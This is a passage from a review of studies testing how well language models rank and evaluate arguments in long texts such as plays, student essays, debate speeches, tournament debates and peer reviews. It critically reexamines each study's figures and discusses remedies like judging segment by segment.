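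The models saw a numbered list of arguments in their original order, without the links between them, and had to rank the arguments by strength. The researchers compared these rankings with the one QuAD computes from the full graph. The best of the six prompts included three worked examples that analysed and listed the links before giving the ranking. The models also had to list the links, and the researchers scored this list separately. A link counted as correct only if the model gave the right two arguments, direction and type.

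The table gives the average over the four models. The ranking scores are Spearman correlations, and the link scores are F1 scores with zero, one or three worked examples.

| Text | Arguments | Ranking, plain prompt | Ranking, best prompt | Links, no examples | Links, one example | Links, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
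| Act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Debatepedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The results of Sanayei and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that smaller inputs consistently lead to better performance. Of the three acts, the models ranked arguments best in Act 3, the shortest, but they did worse on Act 2 than on Act 1, the longest. With the plain prompt, they did no better on the short Debatepedia debates than on Act 1. Without examples, they recovered the links in Act 1 slightly better than those in any shorter text. Claude 3 Sonnet, when told to reason step by step without examples, scored 0.47 on Act 1 and only 0.22 on Act 3.

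Chance could also explain much of the difference between the acts. With only 11 arguments, a random ranking would have a correlation above 0.32 or below −0.32 about a third of the time. Averaging four models over three runs doesn't remove this problem, because they all rank the same 11 arguments. Each act also covers a different part of the jury's discussion, and one part may be easier to follow. The models may know the play from their training data, too.

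The link scores with examples are better evidence that length affects performance. With one worked example, the average F1 fell from 0.71 on the shortest act to 0.56 on the longest. But the growing number of possible pairs could explain all of this drop, since it is smaller than the drop from 0.75 to 0.47 in the calculation above.

The reference scores would also keep the correlations below 1 even for an excellent judge. QuAD started every argument at 0.5, whatever its quality, so a model that noticed a weak argument and ranked it low could lose marks. Any argument that nobody supports or attacks stays at exactly 0.5, so a model has to put such arguments in some order even though their reference scores are equal.

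The comparison between acts is only suggestive, but the study also includes a controlled test of order. The researchers put each debate's arguments in five random orders while keeping the links between them, which left QuAD's scores unchanged. Llama 3 70B's rankings got worse in 11 of 12 combinations of prompt and text collection. With the best prompt, its correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play and from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia. The model evidently used the order of the conversation to work out which argument answers which. People do the same and would probably also struggle with a shuffled debate.

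With the best prompt, the models ranked arguments within the middle two quarters of the Debatepedia debates better than within the first or last. The correlation was 0.41 for the first quarter, about 0.7 for the middle two and 0.51 for the last. If the models had lost track of the middle, one would expect the correlations to be lowest there. These figures are rough because each quarter contains only about three arguments per debate.

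### Student essays

The tests of essays, speeches and scientific texts below have no shorter version of the same task, so they can show that a long task is hard but not that its length makes it hard.

In *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues scored 500 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Raters gave each essay a level from 0 to 4 on six skills, including evaluating evidence, dealing with counterarguments and avoiding fallacies. The table shows how closely each model agreed with the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how often it chose the same level.

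| Model | Alpha | Same level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rubric only | 0.49 | 54% |
| GPT-5, three examples per level | 0.54 | 53% |
| ModernBERT, trained on the labels | 0.54 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the labels | 0.61 | 60% |

The researchers set an alpha of 0.6 as the minimum for their human raters, and only the trained Llama reached it. In the final training round, the first group of raters reached alphas of between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the skill. Those figures come from only ten essays, so a direct comparison with the models would be unreliable.

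GPT-5 is far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so its lower score probably has more to do with how these raters used their scale than with reading a whole essay. Even the trained Llama had learned little about some of the skills. On evaluating evidence, for example, it always chose the most common level, which was right for about 78% of essays but gave an alpha of only 0.23.

The labels also have gaps unrelated to the models. The raters did not have the writing prompts or the source texts that some students used, so they sometimes couldn't tell a fact from an opinion. 46% of the essays included no counterargument, which leaves fewer cases for testing whether a model can follow an objection through a text to its reply.

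Favero and colleagues also had models rate each segment of an essay as ineffective, adequate or effective. When given the correct segments, the best small open model reached an F1 of 45%. When it had to find the segments itself, its F1 averaged about 35% across the three ratings, and human raters agreed with fewer than one in six of its "effective" ratings. Training usually made the ratings worse, although it clearly helped models segment essays and label each segment's type. The researchers suspect that the human quality ratings are inconsistent, which would limit how much a better model could raise the score.

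### Debate speeches

Models look much better as judges in *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), which uses 631 opening speeches averaging about 600 words. Experienced human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems, including the older language model GPT-2 and IBM's Project Debater, produced the rest. Fifteen crowd workers had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The researchers asked 23 models the same question.

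Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen 2.5 72B agreed with them slightly better. A model that gives typical scores can match each rater better than two people with different tastes match each other, so this result doesn't show that Qwen is a better judge than a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that judge software tasks, where combining the labels of raters who disagreed often made the models appear to match or surpass humans.

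Most of the larger models also ranked the speeches in an order close to that of the raters' average scores, although OpenAI's o3 did worse than expected. But the speeches range from those by expert debaters to those by GPT-2, which often ramble. A judge could get much of the order right by spotting the incoherent speeches, without weighing the arguments in the good ones.

The models and the raters differed more in the level of their scores. The stronger models gave lower scores overall, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, as the raters did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, nearly two points less than the raters. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging over fifteen people smooths out extreme human scores. That would narrow the spread of scores but not raise a whole group's average. The crowd workers may have been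 too generous to GPT-2, in which case the models' scores are closer to what the speeches deserve.

The five best judges from different model families also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human debaters. No people rated the new speeches, so the judges may simply have preferred their style. GPT-4.1 writes tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches are transcripts of spoken debate.

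These results are hard to reconcile with a simple effect of length. Llama 3.3 70B, one of those five judges, agreed with crowd workers on only 53% of pairs of much shorter arguments in Ocampo and colleagues' study. The most likely explanation is that the speeches vary more in quality and have fifteen ratings each, which makes their order easier to predict. Comparing scores from two benchmarks therefore can't isolate the effect of length, even if the task has the same name in both.

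### Hour-long debates

*DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 32 whole debates from university tournaments. Each debate has eight speeches of about seven minutes, given by four teams, two on each side. The teams have 15 minutes to prepare, without internet access, so they rely more on principles and plausible examples than on statistics. An opening speech doesn't respond to other speakers, but the last two speakers are supposed to identify the main disagreements and explain why their team won them, so a model has to keep track of what everyone else said to judge their speeches.

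The input averages about 32,000 tokens, and the judging manual in the prompt is more than 18,000 tokens long. If the average includes the manual, the debate makes up less than half of the input. The model also has to learn and apply a long set of rules, which is a separate difficulty from following a long debate.

When o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked the four teams, each model was off by about one place per team on average. A random ranking would be off by 1.25 places, so the models were only a little better than chance. Of the three, o1 was best at ranking both teams and speakers.

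On the individual scores, which can range from 50 to 100, the models came within five points of the official judges about 70% of the time. This is no better than giving every speech the average score, because the official scores are tightly bunched, with an average of 80.25 and a standard deviation of 2.69. The average would be within five points at least 71% of the time, and about 94% of the time if the scores follow a bell curve. The models' poor result could partly come from using the scale differently, as with the debate speeches, but their team rankings, which don't depend on the level of the scores, were also poor.

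DebateBench provides little evidence that length in particular caused the models' poor performance. Tiwari and colleagues did not test the models on single speeches or shortened debates, and they tested only three models, none of them recent. Experienced judges can also disagree about a close debate, and the official results don't record how often they did.

Political debate is also difficult because much of what people say isn't an argument. *Comparing and Modeling Argumentation in German Political Communication across Arenas* (2026) counts 22 arguments per 100 sentences in parliamentary debates, 12 in a health committee and only 3 in government press conferences. The models marked too few arguments in parliament (8 to 14 per 100 sentences), and nearly all marked far too many in the press conferences. Google's Gemma 3 marked 26 per 100 sentences there, so at most 3 of those 26 could be right.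 Almost every model scored below 10% on exact matches, though exact matching is a harsh standard. The differences between the three settings show that the genre of a long text can matter as much as its length.

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) gives a reason not to use agreement between models as a substitute for human labels on long debates. Strong models often agreed closely when judging turns in a debate, partly because some came from the same model family, but accuracy estimates based on that agreement did not reliably match the official scores.

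### Scientific papers and reviews

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tests models on seven tasks drawn from research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals, and concludes that even frontier models struggle with scientific argument. The strongest models tested were OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with input length. o3 was 96% accurate at finding testable claims in the abstracts of grant proposals, but only 49.5% accurate at deciding whether a single sentence in an author's reply agrees with a reviewer's comment, disputes it or makes no argument. Gemini scored 32.5% on the second task, about the same as guessing. These sentences can be hard to classify because authors disagree politely. An author who writes "We thank the reviewer and have clarified this point" might be conceding a mistake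 or implying that the reviewer misread the paper.

In a third task, the models had to decide whether a sentence supports a scientific claim, contradicts it or does neither. About 98% of the sentences do neither, so o3's accuracy of 99% is barely better than always answering "neither", and Gemini's 94.5% is worse. The F1 score was 50% for o3 and 44% for Gemini.

In the remaining tasks, models wrote replies to reviewers, summaries of several reviews, and answers that combined evidence from different passages. These tasks depend on longer texts, but the researchers scored the models' answers by similarity to a human-written text, which is a poor measure of whether the argument is good. Some very low scores probably reflect failures to answer. For example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.4 out of 100 on replies to reviewers, and almost any relevant English text would score far higher.

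A 3-billion-parameter Llama classified authors' replies better than o3 after being trained on explained answers and then rewarded for correct and well-supported ones. This suggests that o3's low score, much like GPT-5's on the student essays, came partly from unfamiliarity with the categories.

### Newer models on whole essays

Some evidence suggests that newer models can reliably pick out the content of a whole essay. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to extract the main and supporting arguments from essays in two public debate series. The human-written essays had a median length of 352 words in one series and 1,150 in the other. One of the researchers checked the results for 30 of them and found that all 30 main arguments were right, all 134 supporting arguments were in the text, and no important ones were missing.

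Much of the apparently huge improvement over Pirozelli and colleagues' F1 of 0.33 for finding components comes from the marking. Their score rose to about 0.82 when they allowed for slightly different boundaries, and checking only whether a paraphrase is faithful is more lenient still. The check was also small. A model that got one main argument in ten wrong would still have about a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right. The researchers also did not ask for the links between supporting arguments or for attacks, which earlier systems did worst on.

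Gemini also rated each essay's overall stance on a five-step scale from strong opposition to strong support, and gave the same rating as a human annotator on 14 of 20 essays. When it decided whether the main arguments of two essays were substantially the same, it agreed with each of two annotators on 93% of pairs. These tasks require reading an essay as a whole, but not judging how good its reasoning is.

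A model that can find the arguments in a text may still judge them badly. Kim and colleagues found that evaluators designed to predict human preferences favoured common arguments, as well as essays written by language models. Such an evaluator could mark down an essay with an unusual but sound argument, even if a model had extracted that argument perfectly.

### Giving a model less to judge at once

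One remedy is to assess the text in parts. Favero and colleagues found that small models tended to mix up labels when they classified a whole essay at once, so the researchers asked about one segment at a time and kept the full essay in the prompt for context. Debatrix, a 2024 system described by Sternlicht and colleagues, judges a debate speech by speech and carries forward its analysis of earlier speeches instead of their full text.

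Carrying forward an analysis saves space but can preserve a mistake. Suppose a model reads the column one paragraph at a time. If it writes in its notes on the second paragraph that the shopkeepers are worried about deliveries, it can still see that S6 is false when it reaches the third. If it instead uses the columnist's wording and writes that the shopkeepers want motorists to rule every street, it no longer has the original objection to compare with the straw man. The notes should therefore quote each objection and record whether anyone has answered it.

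Another remedy is to have the model list the links before it gives a verdict. In Sanayei and colleagues' study, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a list of links raised the average correlation on the play from 0.11 to 0.31, even with no examples in the prompt. The improvement might come from the reasoning, the list or both. The correlation rose about as much on the shortest act (from 0.25 to 0.43) as on the longest (from 0.10 to 0.25), so the prompt seems to help with debates in general rather than just long ones.

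A model can also gather the relevant passages first and reason only about those. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* describes a version in which the model retrieves the evidence before solving the problem. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona used a search program to select passages from long documents for their training examples. Gathering passages first works well if it is clear from the question what to look for. Someone who asks whether S4 contains an objection will find it easily, but S6 is only a claim that no one has given a reason, so a search for similar wording could miss a sentence about deliveries.

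Several judges can also discuss a case, but this is expensive and doesn't always help. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* used a method that needs more than ten rounds of exchange for each item, which made a full test with frontier models too expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which one person and two model judges followed a debate about a question with a right answer and then discussed it. One group of model judges improved from 84% to 99% correct after the debate but lost the gain during the discussion. The human judges improved less after the debate but kept improving during the discussion.
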